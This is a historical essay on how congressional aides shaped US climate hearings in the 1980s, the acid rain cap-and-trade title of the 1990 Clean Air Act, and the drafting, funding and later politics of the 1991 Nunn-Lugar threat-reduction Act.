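The first was Tom Grumbly, staff director of a House science subcommittee that could investigate but not write laws. Its chairman, Al Gore, was a young Tennessee Democrat who wanted weekly hearings that the press would cover. Grumbly's list of subjects included a cancer researcher who had faked results and the dangers of salt. He had left out the greenhouse effect because it had no villain and no obvious victim. The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) reports that Gore overruled him and that Grumbly's doubts about the subject proved correct. Members drifted in and out of the hearing on 31 July 1981, and that night's television news covered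 baseball and a butter surplus instead.

Committee staff then heard that the White House planned to abolish the Energy Department's carbon dioxide research programme, which gave them an opponent. On 25 March 1982 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told Gore's subcommittee that warming would exceed natural variation within 10 or 20 years. The room was nearly empty, but CBS covered the subject for three minutes that evening, and the research programme mostly survived. Hansen got no new money. The department had already declined to fund his climate modelling, and he had to lay off five people.

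Gore was not yet asking for limits on fossil fuels because he thought Congress needed more scientific certainty first. But Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican, complained at the hearing that members had heard the same warning for five years and never proposed a law.

In October 1983 a National Academy of Sciences panel advised caution rather than panic, and press interest collapsed. Curtis Moore, a Republican aide on the Senate environment committee, found a way to revive it. In the spring of 1986 he told Pomerance that the greenhouse effect was not a political problem, because political problems have solutions and this one had none, and no politician wants to go near a certain failure. He proposed linking it to ozone, because scientists had just found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and governments were already negotiating a treaty on the chemicals responsible.

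With Moore's help, Pomerance persuaded John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, to hold hearings on 10 and 11 June 1986. On the first day, a NASA scientist showed an animation of the ozone hole spreading across Antarctica. The second day was about climate, and the room was so full that four men sat on a window sill. Chafee called for the United States to negotiate a climate agreement with the Soviet Union. Climate was back on front pages, though some of the coverage confused it with ozone depletion, and a network newsreader warned that the ozone hole could cause floods.

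The third aide was David Harwood, who worked for Timothy Wirth, a new Democratic senator from Colorado. Wirth asked him to turn the science into a national energy bill. Hansen had testified to a Senate committee in November 1987 and concluded that nobody would pay attention to global warming in cold weather. Wirth chaired the next hearing on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, on a day when the temperature in Washington reached 98 degrees. His office told reporters beforehand that Hansen would make a major statement, and just before the start Wirth moved him to the top of the witness list. Hansen said, with 99 percent confidence, that the world was warming, and that the greenhouse effect was "changing our climate now." The room was hot, and Wirth used to say that his staff had opened the windows the night before so that the air conditioning would fail. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*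 records that he later withdrew the story.

Within days Pomerance met Harwood, Roger Dower of the Congressional Budget Office and an energy researcher to choose a target for cutting emissions. Pomerance suggested 20% by 2000, which Harwood thought ambitious. Dower said that having a number mattered more than which one, and there was no time for a study. Harwood put the target in the speech that Wirth gave to an international conference in Toronto on 27 June, and the conference adopted the 20% figure with a deadline of 2005. This was fast and skilful work, but it produced only a goal, and no one in the meeting had a law that would achieve it.

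Members had introduced 32 climate bills by the end of 1988. The most prominent was Wirth's, which had 18 co-sponsors from both parties. It would have set a national goal of a global agreement by 1992 and ordered the Energy Department to plan cuts in energy use of at least 2% a year, but it did not pass. The measures that became law were much milder. A bill of Joseph Biden's, which Congress attached to the State Department's authorisation in December 1987, required the administration to develop a national climate policy. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 organised federal research and required regular assessments for Congress. In 1992 the Senate approved a climate treaty that contained no binding limits, partly because John Sununu, the first President Bush's chief of staff, had opposed them since 1989.

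### Ten years of acid rain bills

The same Congress and White House agreed in 1990 on deep cuts in another pollutant from coal. Sulfur dioxide from power plants, many in the Ohio Valley, turned to acid in the air and fell on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away in New England, New York and Canada. The 1970 Act had made this worse in one respect, because it limited pollution near the ground and utilities met the limits partly by building taller chimneys.

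Senator George Mitchell, who had been Muskie's assistant from 1962 to 1965 and took over his Senate seat in 1980, introduced the first acid rain control bill in 1981. It would have cut annual emissions by ten million tons across 31 eastern and midwestern states, which then emitted about 24 million. The environment committee approved acid rain legislation in 1982, 1984 and 1987, according to Bosse's *George J. Mitchell* (2018), but none of it became law.

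The Reagan administration answered each time that it needed more research. In 1982 an EPA official said important findings would come within two or three years. In 1987 the agency's head called Mitchell's latest bill too expensive and scientifically weak. Mitchell replied that he had been hearing the same thing for seven years.

The main difficulty was that Ohio and Indiana would pay for the cuts, while Maine would get most of the visible benefit. An old plant had two main ways to comply, and both had opponents. It could install a scrubber, an expensive device that removes sulfur from the exhaust gas, but its customers would face higher bills. Or it could buy low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, but miners in West Virginia and Illinois would lose their jobs. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate Democrats until the end of 1988, did not want to bring a bill requiring the cuts to the floor.

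By 1989 committee aides had a decade of drafts, testimony and cost estimates, and a target of about ten million tons that all sides recognised. But they still had no cost-sharing plan that a majority would accept. Then Mitchell replaced Byrd as majority leader, and George Bush, who had promised clean air legislation in his campaign, replaced Reagan.

### Economists, the Environmental Defense Fund and the White House

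Economists had been recommending tradable permits since the 1960s. In 1968 the Canadian economist John Dales proposed that a government decide how much pollution to allow in total, issue permits for that amount, and let firms buy and sell them. Firms that could clean up cheaply would cut more of their pollution and sell their spare permits to the rest. The government would not need to know which firms could clean up cheaply. The EPA had already let oil refiners trade rights to put lead in petrol, but nobody had run a national market of the kind Dales described.

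Many environmentalists disliked the idea because it seemed to give companies a licence to pollute. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) was an exception, and its economist Daniel Dudek worked out how to apply trading to acid rain. In 1988 Senator Wirth, who had arranged Hansen's hearing, sponsored a study called Project 88 with John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican. The economist Robert Stavins directed the study, which presented trading to the next president as a cheaper way to protect the environment.

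Bush's White House counsel, Boyden Gray, liked markets and disliked detailed regulation, and he and other officials worked with EDF on a plan. EDF wanted a fixed limit on total emissions, and the plan provided one. Ordinary pollution standards limit each plant, so the total can rise as people build more plants. The plan also let companies choose how to comply, as the White House wanted. In June 1989 Bush proposed cutting annual sulfur dioxide emissions to ten million tons below 1980 levels and letting companies trade emission permits. Even Sununu had signed New Hampshire's acid rain law as governor and lobbied Reagan for a 50% cut.

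Joseph Goffman, an associate counsel on the Senate environment committee in 1989 and 1990, handled Title IV, the acid rain part of the bill. Harvard Law School says he "authored" it. Goffman himself says, in the *Statement of Joseph Goffman* (2022), that he was the lead staffer on these provisions and that utilities took part in writing them. His account is more believable, since the administration had sent Congress a trading plan that EDF had helped shape. Goffman later worked on carbon bills in the Senate and at the EPA.

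Committee aides still had a great deal to do, because the plan had to become a statute that 51 senators, and in practice 60, would support. In early 1990 the whole clean air bill looked vulnerable to a filibuster, so Mitchell took it off the floor and held three weeks of private late-night talks in his office to reach a compromise. Free permits helped, because negotiators could give a state extra ones without weakening anyone else's standard. The final law gave plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio a bonus of 200,000 permits a year until 2000, and it set aside a reserve for plants that installed scrubbers. Byrd's proposal to pay coal miners who lost their jobs failed by one vote.

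Billings and Jorling both took part in the 1990 negotiations, Billings for a California air quality agency and Jorling as New York's environmental commissioner. Billings still opposed cost tests. According to the EPA's tribute *Remembering an Environmental and Public Health Pioneer*, when someone proposed that the EPA should never require a measure costing more than $5,000 per ton of pollution, he said this put the price of clean air at $2.50 a pound. Congress left the proposal out. The final bill passed the Senate 89 to 10 and the House 401 to 25, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine, and Bush signed it in November 1990.

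### How Title IV works

Title IV is a cap-and-trade law. Its final cap on sulfur dioxide from power plants is 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they emitted in 1980. The government divides the cap into allowances of one ton each. After each year ends, a plant must hand in one allowance for every ton it emitted.

Most plants got their allowances free, based on their past fuel use. The law multiplied a plant's average yearly fuel use in 1985–87 by an allowed emission rate. In the first phase, from 1995 to 1999, the rate was 2.5 pounds per million British thermal units of heat (mmBtu), and it applied to 110 of the dirtiest plants, which the statute lists by name. In the second phase, from 2000, the basic rate fell to 1.2 pounds per mmBtu and the law covered nearly all fossil-fuelled plants.

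Take a large coal plant with a baseline of 40 million mmBtu. There are 2,000 pounds in a ton, so in the first phase it gets

40,000,000 × 2.5 ÷ 2,000 = 50,000 allowances a year.

In the second phase it gets

40,000,000 × 1.2 ÷ 2,000 = 24,000 allowances a year.

The real figures differ slightly, because the EPA holds back 2.8% of allowances for a yearly auction and reduces second-phase allocations to fit under the cap. The plant's allocation does not depend on what it does after 1987, so burning more coal earns it no extra allowances. New plants get no free allowances and must buy them.

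Suppose two such plants each emit 80,000 tons of sulfur dioxide in the first phase, 30,000 tons more than each plant's allowances cover. Plant A is on a railway line from Wyoming and can switch to cleaner coal for $150 per ton of sulfur dioxide avoided. Plant B would need a scrubber, which would cost $500 per ton avoided. Plant A agrees to sell allowances to Plant B for $300 each.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Both |
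|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if each cuts 30,000 tons | $4.5 million | $15 million | $19.5 million |
| Tons cut with trading | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Cost of those cuts | $9 million | $0 | $9 million |
| Sale of 30,000 allowances | receives $9 million | pays $9 million | $0 |
| Final cost with trading | $0 | $9 million | $9 million |

Both plants are better off, and together they emit 100,000 tons either way. Plant B still emits as much as before, which is why critics called the allowances licences to pollute. Under the law, however, a plant that buys allowances must still meet the limits that protect the air around it.

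Plant A can save its 30,000 spare allowances instead of selling them, and use them after 2000, when its yearly supply drops to 24,000. This option, called banking, gave utilities a reason to cut emissions early.

**Monitoring and penalties.** The owner of each large coal unit must continuously measure the sulfur dioxide in its chimney and report the readings to the EPA. If Plant B emitted 80,000 tons with only 50,000 allowances, its owner would owe $2,000 for each excess ton, or $60 million, and would lose 30,000 allowances from the following year. The penalty, which rises with inflation, has been many times the price of an allowance. Almost no one has had to pay it, because buying enough allowances was far less expensive than falling short.

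### What happened to emissions and costs

By the EPA's figures, power plants emitted 15.7 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 11.2 million in 2000. The first-phase plants cut emissions far more than they had to and had banked over 11 million allowances by the end of 1999. Emissions fell below the final cap in 2007, and by 2010 they were a little over 5 million tons.

The programme also cost less than expected. The EPA had forecast about $6 billion a year for the full programme, but later government estimates put the actual cost at between $1 billion and $2 billion. Industry representatives had talked of allowances at $1,500 each, but in the mid-1990s they sold for $100 to $200. Trading was not the only reason. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, which made Wyoming coal much cheaper to haul east, and some plants would have switched to it anyway. Economists who compare Title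 IV with a uniform limit on every plant generally find that trading saved money, but less than the gap between forecast and actual cost suggests.

The benefits were also a surprise. Lakes recovered slowly. Sulfur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in, and later studies found that preventing early deaths was worth far more than the benefits to fish. Health experts had testified about these effects at a Senate hearing in 1987, but the debate was mostly about lakes and forests.

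The drafters had fixed the number of allowances in the statute, so the EPA could not lower the cap when the health evidence became stronger. In 2005 it tried to get the same result by making plants in eastern states hand in more allowances per ton, but a court ruled against it. A replacement rule in 2011 set separate state limits with new allowances. The old allowances were soon almost worthless, and trading in the market that Goffman had worked on nearly stopped, but plants still had to obey the new limits and emissions kept falling.

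## How staff helped write the Nunn-Lugar Act in 1991

Congress passed Nunn-Lugar less than four months after the event that prompted it, whereas it had taken ten years to agree on acid rain. The aides had only six days between starting their draft and the Senate vote, but they already knew why a larger bill with much the same purpose had failed the week before.

### The coup and the bill that failed

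On 18 August 1991 Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his villa in Crimea, and the next day declared a state of emergency. The coup collapsed within three days, but the central government never recovered its authority, and one republic after another declared independence. The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons. The long-range ones were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The short-range ones, which are smaller and easier to steal, were in fourteen of the fifteen republics, according to Newman's *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2001), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with congressional aides.

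On 28 August Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed taking $1 billion from the defence budget for emergency aid to the Soviet Union. He was thinking mainly of food and medicine, and feared that a hungry winter would bring chaos to a nuclear power.

Nunn, who chaired the Senate's Armed Services Committee, was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest shortly after the coup when another participant invited him to Moscow. He met Gorbachev there and came home alarmed about who would control the weapons. He had already written in early 1990 that turmoil in the Soviet Union was raising the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear use.

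While the two committees were in conference over the yearly defence authorisation bill, Nunn and Aspin combined their ideas into one $1 billion proposal. The president could spend the money on food aid, on moving, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons, on converting arms factories to civilian work, on cleaning up military sites, and on retraining and housing officers of the Soviet missile forces. Soskis documents these uses in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), a collection of sources on the episode published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

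On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and in October Gorbachev made a similar promise. The Soviet Union had now committed to destroying thousands of warheads, but it had neither the plants to dismantle them nor anywhere safe to store them.

American politics was turning against foreign aid. The country was in a recession, and on 30 October the House defeated the yearly foreign aid bill by 262 votes to 159. A few days later Harris Wofford, a Democrat who had campaigned on domestic problems, beat Bush's former attorney general for a Senate seat in Pennsylvania. Members of both parties criticized the Nunn-Aspin plan. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, was "outraged" that the first billion dollars saved by the end of the Cold War would go to the Soviet Union. Alfonse D'Amato, a New York Republican, accused the sponsors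 of playing Santa Claus. David Bonior, the House Democrats' whip, said Congress should "take care of our own."

The White House did not help. Aspin said that senior officials, including Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, had worked closely with the sponsors on the text, yet Cheney publicly called the plan foolish. The sponsors had also made a mistake by adding the proposal in conference, which meant neither chamber had debated it. Newman thinks colleagues were right to complain that nobody had consulted them. On 13 November Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal to avoid a filibuster of the whole defence bill.

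### Six days in November

David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, invited the experts who briefed Nunn and Lugar on Tuesday 19 November. His foundation had paid for much of their research. William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, joined Ashton Carter at the briefing. Carter presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study he had just finished at Harvard with Kurt Campbell, Steven Miller and Charles Zraket. The study explained how Soviet control of nuclear weapons could break down if republics seceded or public order collapsed, and recommended an American assistance programme.

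Carter did not bring a bill, and a former Harvard colleague later said he had not gone to the meeting to pitch any particular programme. Carter and Perry wrote in a 1999 memoir that the senators and their aides were already "working on a similar scheme". Carter and Perry remember meeting in Nunn's office, but Nunn, Lugar and the aide Richard Combs remember meeting in Lugar's.

The three aides who stayed to draft with Carter had different experience. Robert Bell, of the Armed Services staff, had gone through the secret negotiating record of the 1972 missile defence treaty with Nunn in the 1980s, so he had seen an administration reinterpret a treaty whose meaning the Senate thought was settled. Combs, who also worked for Nunn, had been a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow. Kenneth Myers advised Lugar, who had chaired the Foreign Relations Committee in 1985 and 1986 and could speak to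 Republicans whom Nunn could not easily reach. Bell and Combs had also just seen Nunn's first attempt fail.

On Thursday 21 November Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators from both parties to breakfast, and Carter repeated the briefing. Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining that followed, and Carter and Perry say only that not all of the support was "motivated strictly by the problem at hand." The group settled on $500 million for dealing with weapons and a separate $200 million for flying in food and medicine. On Friday Nunn and Lugar argued in the Washington Post that the money was a prudent investment against a threat that the United States would otherwise have to deter.

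They could no longer use the defence bill, so they needed another bill to carry the amendment. They chose H.R. 3807, which let the United States give surplus tanks and guns to NATO allies instead of destroying them under a new treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Few senators had heard of the bill, but Cheney wanted it passed. Joseph Biden, who was managing it on the floor, supported the amendment. On Saturday the Senate agreed to limit the amendments senators could offer to a fixed list, which included Nunn-Lugar. This limit protected Nunn-Lugar from many hostile amendments in the last week of the session.

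The main obstacle on Monday 25 November was jurisdiction over the money. Robert Byrd, who had given up leading the Senate's Democrats to chair the Appropriations Committee, saw that the original amendment would have committed defence funds without going through his committee. At Byrd's suggestion, Nunn changed it so that the president could transfer money only "to the extent provided in appropriations Acts." According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Nunn explained that he had meant to attach the text to a spending bill. He and Lugar had also written to Byrd asking for the funds, but Nunn had only just signed the letter, and it reached Byrd during the debate.

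Byrd then became an active supporter. He offered his own amendment urging the negotiators on an emergency spending bill to find the money that week, because otherwise nothing could happen until February. He also told West Virginia voters, for the record, that the money was not foreign aid, which he had opposed for years.

The Senate adopted Nunn-Lugar by 86 votes to 8. All eight opponents were Republicans. Leahy and D'Amato, who had attacked the earlier plan, voted in favour. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, one of the most conservative senators and a co-sponsor of the amendment, was absent. The House approved the bill shortly afterwards by voice vote, with help from John Murtha and Joseph McDade, two Pennsylvanians on its appropriations committee. Negotiators on the spending bill cut the weapons money from $500 million to $400 million and the airlift from $200 million to $100 million. Bush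 signed the Act on 12 December.

Several published accounts get details of that week wrong. Carter and Perry date the Senate vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day, and say the amendment was to the annual defence bill. A 2010 case study from the National Defense University calls Helms a committee chairman, but Claiborne Pell chaired Foreign Relations in 1991, and Biden addressed him as chairman in the debate. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported that the White House supported the new version. But when Byrd asked in the Senate that day whether it did, the Republican leader, Robert Dole, answered, "We do not yet know." Nunn said he had heard neither opposition nor positive support from the administration. The newspaper also gives the vote on the airlift as 87 to 7. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1991) lists that count for a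 different amendment that evening, which asked the president to plan longer-term economic help. The two votes may have come out the same, or the reporter may have confused them.

### What the Act allowed

The weapons programme is Title II of the U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991). It permits cooperation to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons; to transport, store, disable and safeguard them in connection with their destruction; and to set up verifiable safeguards against their spread. The aides had dropped factory conversion, retraining and housing.

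Title II provided no new money. Congress had already approved a defence budget of about $291 billion for the year, and the Act let the president transfer up to $400 million of it, about 0.14 percent, from operation and maintenance accounts or the Pentagon's working capital. Under Byrd's change, the president could not use this authority until an appropriations law repeated it. The U.S. Congress' *H.J.RES.157* (1991), the emergency spending bill, repeated it in one paragraph on 27 November. The money could not come from training, equipment maintenance or anything else the secretary of defense considered essential to readiness.

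This arrangement had a political advantage, because no domestic programme would lose money and members could say they were spending defence money on defence. But all the money had to come from things the Pentagon had already planned to do, which gave its officials a reason to go slowly. The $400 million was also only a maximum, and the president could lawfully have spent none of it.

Before any help went to a country, the president had to certify to Congress that it was "committed to" six things:

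- spending substantial resources of its own on destroying the weapons
- avoiding military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction that it destroyed
- keeping nuclear material and other parts from destroyed weapons out of new ones
- helping the United States verify the destruction
- complying with all relevant arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including the protection of minorities

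Staff chose the words "committed to" as a compromise between senators who wanted strict conditions and those who wanted none. The president had to certify only that a country was committed to these things, not that it was already doing them. A stricter test would probably have stopped the programme before it began. During the debate, William Cohen, a Maine Republican, complained that the Soviet army had moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment out of Europe to avoid the limits in the conventional forces treaty. Any president would have found it hard to certify full compliance after that.

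The phrase was already in the text Nunn introduced, so the drafters had settled on it before the debate. Some supporters described the conditions as tougher than they were. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, told the Senate that the president must certify that the Soviets "have met these obligations and more" before any money could be spent. John Chafee, the Rhode Island Republican who had held the 1986 climate hearings, said that aid could go only to a government in compliance with its agreements. Biden thought any conditions were illogical, because destroying Soviet weapons served American interests however Moscow behaved. All three voted for the amendment. Even under the weaker test, the first certifications did not come until April 1992.

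The Act is also vague, perhaps less deliberately, about whether the "nuclear weapons" to be destroyed are warheads or the missiles and bombers that carry them. Newman found that several senior people, including Cheney, took the term to mean warheads, which Russia would not let Americans touch. He thought this confusion probably made the programme easier to fund, since critics might otherwise have objected that the most dangerous part of each weapon was staying intact.

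The drafters were more careful about who could receive help. The Senate's text covered the Soviet republics, "including those which may gain independence" later, and the final version covers "any successor entity." Without such wording the law might have lapsed almost at once, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks after Bush signed it. The final version also has a section, missing from Nunn's amendment, that directs the president to seek repayment, where appropriate, in oil, minerals or other goods. The Senate's list of permitted amendments included nothing similar, so the section almost certainly came from talks with the House.

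Two reporting rules let committee staff track the programme's spending. The president had to notify Congress at least 15 days before committing any funds and name the account they came from. He also had to report every quarter on what the programme had spent and done.

### Why the second bill passed

Nunn and Lugar later called this the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever seen. The two proposals differed in almost every way.

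| | Nunn-Aspin | Nunn-Lugar |
|---|---|---|
| Content | $1 billion for food, weapons, factory conversion, clean-up, retraining and housing | $500 million for weapons only, later $400 million, with the food airlift in a separate amendment |
| Conditions | Spending at the president's discretion | Spending at the president's discretion, after certifying six commitments |
| Partners | Two Democrats who chaired the armed services committees | A Democrat and a Republican, joined by 24 other senators |
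| Timing | Late August to 13 November | 19 to 25 November, in the last days of the session |
| Procedure | Added in conference, with no debate in either chamber | Briefing and breakfast for senators, then a floor debate and a recorded vote |
| Evidence | Mainly the sponsors' own warnings and Nunn's trip to Moscow | The Harvard study, Soviet officials' requests for help and intelligence briefings |

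The change may have been smaller than it looked. Soskis writes that several senators who had voted against Nunn-Aspin changed their votes, but the Senate never voted on Nunn-Aspin. The sponsors withdrew it because they feared a filibuster, which a handful of senators can threaten late in a session. Many of the 86 might have supported the first plan if it had come to a vote. Still, Leahy and D'Amato did change sides, and others probably did too.

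Removing food aid cannot explain much of the result, because the Senate approved the airlift on the same day by a similar margin. The two amendments together came to $700 million, not far below the original $1 billion. Separating them let senators describe the larger sum purely as defence spending. David Boren, the Oklahoma Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, also presented the airlift as a defence measure, which would be used only if the president declared an emergency.

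Public opinion cannot explain it either. Voters had not become fonder of foreign aid in the 12 days between the withdrawal and the vote. But the parties did stop using the subject against each other. For weeks Democrats had been accusing Bush of caring more about foreigners than Americans, and Dole said in the debate that it would be unfair to continue after the Senate had voted for this money. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, agreed that the president should not have to fear that kind of criticism.

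A Republican co-sponsor made the truce much easier to arrange. Nunn and Aspin had been asking Republicans to accept political risk for a plan by two Democrats. With Lugar's name on the amendment, at least eight other Republicans joined as sponsors, including Dole and Helms. The day after Bush signed the Act, Aspin said a few words from the president or a cabinet secretary at the right moment would have saved the original billion-dollar plan. This may be true, but Aspin had an interest in defending his own failed bill.

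### Who deserves the credit

Most published accounts credit some combination of the two senators, the Harvard study, Carnegie and the Soviet visitors. Each played a part, but they affected different things.

Nunn's own conviction explains why there was a bill, since he had raised the danger in 1990, gone to Moscow and drafted legislation with Aspin before Carter briefed him. But it does not explain why the second bill succeeded, because he was just as convinced when he had to withdraw the first.

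The Act's text shows the study's influence. Soskis left open how much of the study went into the Act, and listed reading it among the things he still had to do. Nunn told the Senate that the study's key conclusion was that the changes in the Soviet Union posed three types of danger: weapons might be divided unsafely among new states, people might steal, sell or use them, and weapons or expertise might leave the country. The Act's findings list the same three dangers in the same order and in nearly the same words. The operative clauses are harder to trace to the Harvard study, because Nunn-Aspin already covered transporting, storing and dismantling weapons. So the study seems to have supplied the argument for the programme more than its design. Aspin credited the study with helping as early as December 1991, when there had been little time to embellish the story.

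Carnegie had funded research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, well before the briefing, and it paid for the task force behind the Harvard study through grants to Brookings. The MacArthur Foundation had given Brookings $5 million in 1989 for related work. Both foundations also supported the Aspen Institute's week-long seminars, where members of Congress met scholars. Aspen organised the Budapest conference that led to Nunn's Moscow trip. If that conference was one of these seminars, Carnegie and MacArthur money contributed to Nunn's trip before anyone had written a bill.

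Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed something similar without the study, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast." This is a sensible guess, but his evidence cannot prove it. None of the sources he found most helpful (participants' recollections, a doctoral thesis and the National Defense University's case study) can show how long Nunn would have needed without Carter's briefing. He also suggests treating Nunn-Aspin, a case without the study, as a scientific control. But a control is useful only if little else differs, and the partners, procedure and contents had also changed.

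The political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani, in a 2010 doctoral thesis that Soskis quotes at length, credits a network of American and Soviet experts who agreed about the danger and gave Congress the same advice. She emphasizes four Soviet visitors who came to Washington to ask for help more than other writers do. They were the Gorbachev adviser Alexander Yakovlev, the defence analysts Sergei Rogov and Andrei Kokoshin, and the deputy minister of atomic energy Viktor Mikhailov. Mikhailov told the Senate's Arms Control Observer Group that his country had to destroy 15,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000", and had neither the money nor the facilities to do it. One of the experts Kutchesfahani interviewed said that none of it would have happened without the Russians.

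The debate partly supports this. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican in the Observer Group, said that Soviet scientists had made "a very, very compelling case" and that he had decided to support the amendment. The Act's first finding is that Gorbachev had asked for help, and the second is about the three dangers.

However, sources disagree about when the visits took place. Kutchesfahani puts them between late October and 15 November, and Mikhailov's talk at around 24 October. If she is right, the Soviets made their strongest appeal almost three weeks before Nunn-Aspin collapsed, and the appeal was not enough to save it. Newman puts the visits just after the collapse, and Nunn and Lugar remembered Mikhailov's as coinciding with Carter's briefing. That timing would make the Soviet appeals a much better explanation for the reversal. Boren told the Senate on 25 November that he had met Yakovlev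 and others "this week and last week", so at least some of the contact came late. Kutchesfahani's interviews, given almost twenty years afterwards, are good evidence of who knew and trusted whom, but weaker evidence of what changed a particular senator's mind in a particular week. Soskis also doubts her claim that the visitors persuaded the sponsors to present the bill as national security instead of charity, because American researchers had been making that argument for years.

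The aides left the least evidence of their role. Newman interviewed Myers and several other staff members, but none of his interviewees would let him quote them by name. Combs published an account in 1997. In the passages Soskis quotes, he says that the study reinforced Nunn's conviction and impressed Lugar, but he doesn't mention his own work. Leon Billings had similarly insisted that there was never a Leon Billings amendment. When aides who draft legislation credit their employers, later histories will tend to understate what the aides did.

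The aides can still be credited with the text and the timetable. In six days they reduced a broad aid plan to one that could pass, found wording on the conditions that both Biden and Mack could vote for, and wrote the bill to cover countries that did not yet exist. The sponsors also had a suitable bill to attach it to. Some of this was surely the senators' own doing, and Byrd had to correct the clause on money. But if speed mattered most that November, the aides probably contributed more to it than the study did. Nunn already agreed with the study, and he could not have written a workable statute by himself in the week before Congress adjourned.

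## Threat reduction and arms treaties after the Cold War, 1992 to 2026

Congress authorised $800 million for Nunn-Lugar in its first two years, but $330 million expired before the Pentagon could spend it. In March 1992, three months after Bush signed the Act, former president Richard Nixon called the American response "pathetically inadequate."

Some of the delay came from the Act. The president had to certify each country's commitments, which he did for Russia, Ukraine and Belarus on 8 April 1992 and for Kazakhstan in June. Diplomats then had to negotiate a general legal agreement with each government, and then a separate one for each kind of work. The Act also required the programme to use American technology and technicians where feasible. Pentagon officials took this as a reason to spend the money at home, which meant competitive bidding, appeals and shipping equipment overseas. According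 to Newman, American contractors got about 95% of the work.

The clause slowed the programme but also won it votes. Harold Smith, the Pentagon official in charge of the programme, told a House committee in 1995 that "this program provides taxpayer dollars to U.S. corporations."

The Pentagon, which had to find the money in its existing budget, was also reluctant. Les Aspin said in 1993 that Bush's officials "didn't want to spend the money" because the programme had not been their idea. That year the House Appropriations Committee refused to renew the expired $330 million and voted to give the programme nothing for fiscal 1994, because it concluded that a programme with money left over did not need more. The new Clinton administration, Nunn and Lugar had to lobby to get the full $400 million back. They had to lobby again a year later, when John Murtha, who had helped to pass the original Act,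 tried to delete the next year's money for the same reason.

### A budget line of its own

From fiscal 1994 the programme had its own line in the defence budget, so dismantling Russian missiles no longer took money from Pentagon maintenance. Ashton Carter, who had helped to draft the Act, became one of the assistant secretaries of defense responsible for the programme. The administration renamed it Cooperative Threat Reduction, partly because House members resented a programme named after two senators.

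Aides to Nunn and Lugar were in constant contact with the Pentagon, which often asked for their advice. They also had a steady supply of reports required by the Act and reports from Congress's auditors. For years, however, nobody had to estimate the total cost of the work. Congress first required a multiyear plan in October 1994. Until then, officials asked for $400 million each year mainly because Congress had accepted that figure in 1991. The figure was small enough to avoid serious opposition but had little to do with the number of weapons.

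House appropriators kept objecting to projects that did not look like defence. Richard Combs, Nunn's aide, credited John Deutch, the deputy secretary of defense, with moving several of them to other departments. The Energy Department took over protecting nuclear material, and the State Department took over the centres that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* calls this the programme's "balkanization". Spending on many of the projects rose afterwards, but the agencies knew less and less about one another's work.

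### Cuts and conditions after the 1994 election

The Republicans won both chambers in November 1994. Nunn lost his chairmanship, and many of the new House leaders regarded the programme as foreign aid. For fiscal 1996 the House committee proposed $200 million, and Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee raised the final figure to $300 million. Congress had already stopped paying to convert Russian arms factories. Housing for demobilised Soviet missile officers was even less popular, because the Pentagon was closing bases in the United States and groups of American soldiers and veterans sent the Senate committee large numbers of letters.

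In 1995 Robert Dornan, a California Republican, persuaded the House by 244 votes to 180 to block the money until the president certified that Russia had ended its research on biological weapons. His amendment also removed the phrase "committed to" from the six conditions in the 1991 Act, so the president would have had to certify that Russia was actually meeting them, which he could not honestly do. Senate negotiators dropped the amendment in conference.

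The next year Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, proposed an amendment that set ten conditions on the aid, including an end to the war in Chechnya and to Russian intelligence sharing with Cuba. He also argued that American help freed Russian money for new weapons. Newspapers had just reported that Russia was digging a huge underground military complex in the Urals, and the administration could not say what it was for. Cabinet secretaries, White House staff and outside groups all lobbied against the amendment, and the House rejected it by only 220 to 202. In 1997 the House voted 213 to 205 to stop the money unless Russia cancelled a sale of anti-ship missiles to China. Ron Dellums, the senior Democrat on the committee, used a rare procedure to force a second vote and won it 215 to 206.

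Newman's interviews with aides help explain why these votes were so close. Few members had received more than a cursory briefing on the programme, and most followed senior colleagues they trusted. A senior defence official told Newman that Solomon's amendments became harder to answer each year. So supporters had to explain the programme every year, often to people who had never voted on it.

In June 1996, Nunn, who was about to retire, joined Lugar and Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, in proposing an amendment to train American cities for a nuclear, chemical or biological attack. Nunn's investigators on another Senate subcommittee had laid the groundwork by spending months studying how Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, made the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The amendment also provided equipment for customs officers and more money to secure weapons material in Russia.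 Its domestic measures gave members who cared only about an attack at home a reason to vote for it.

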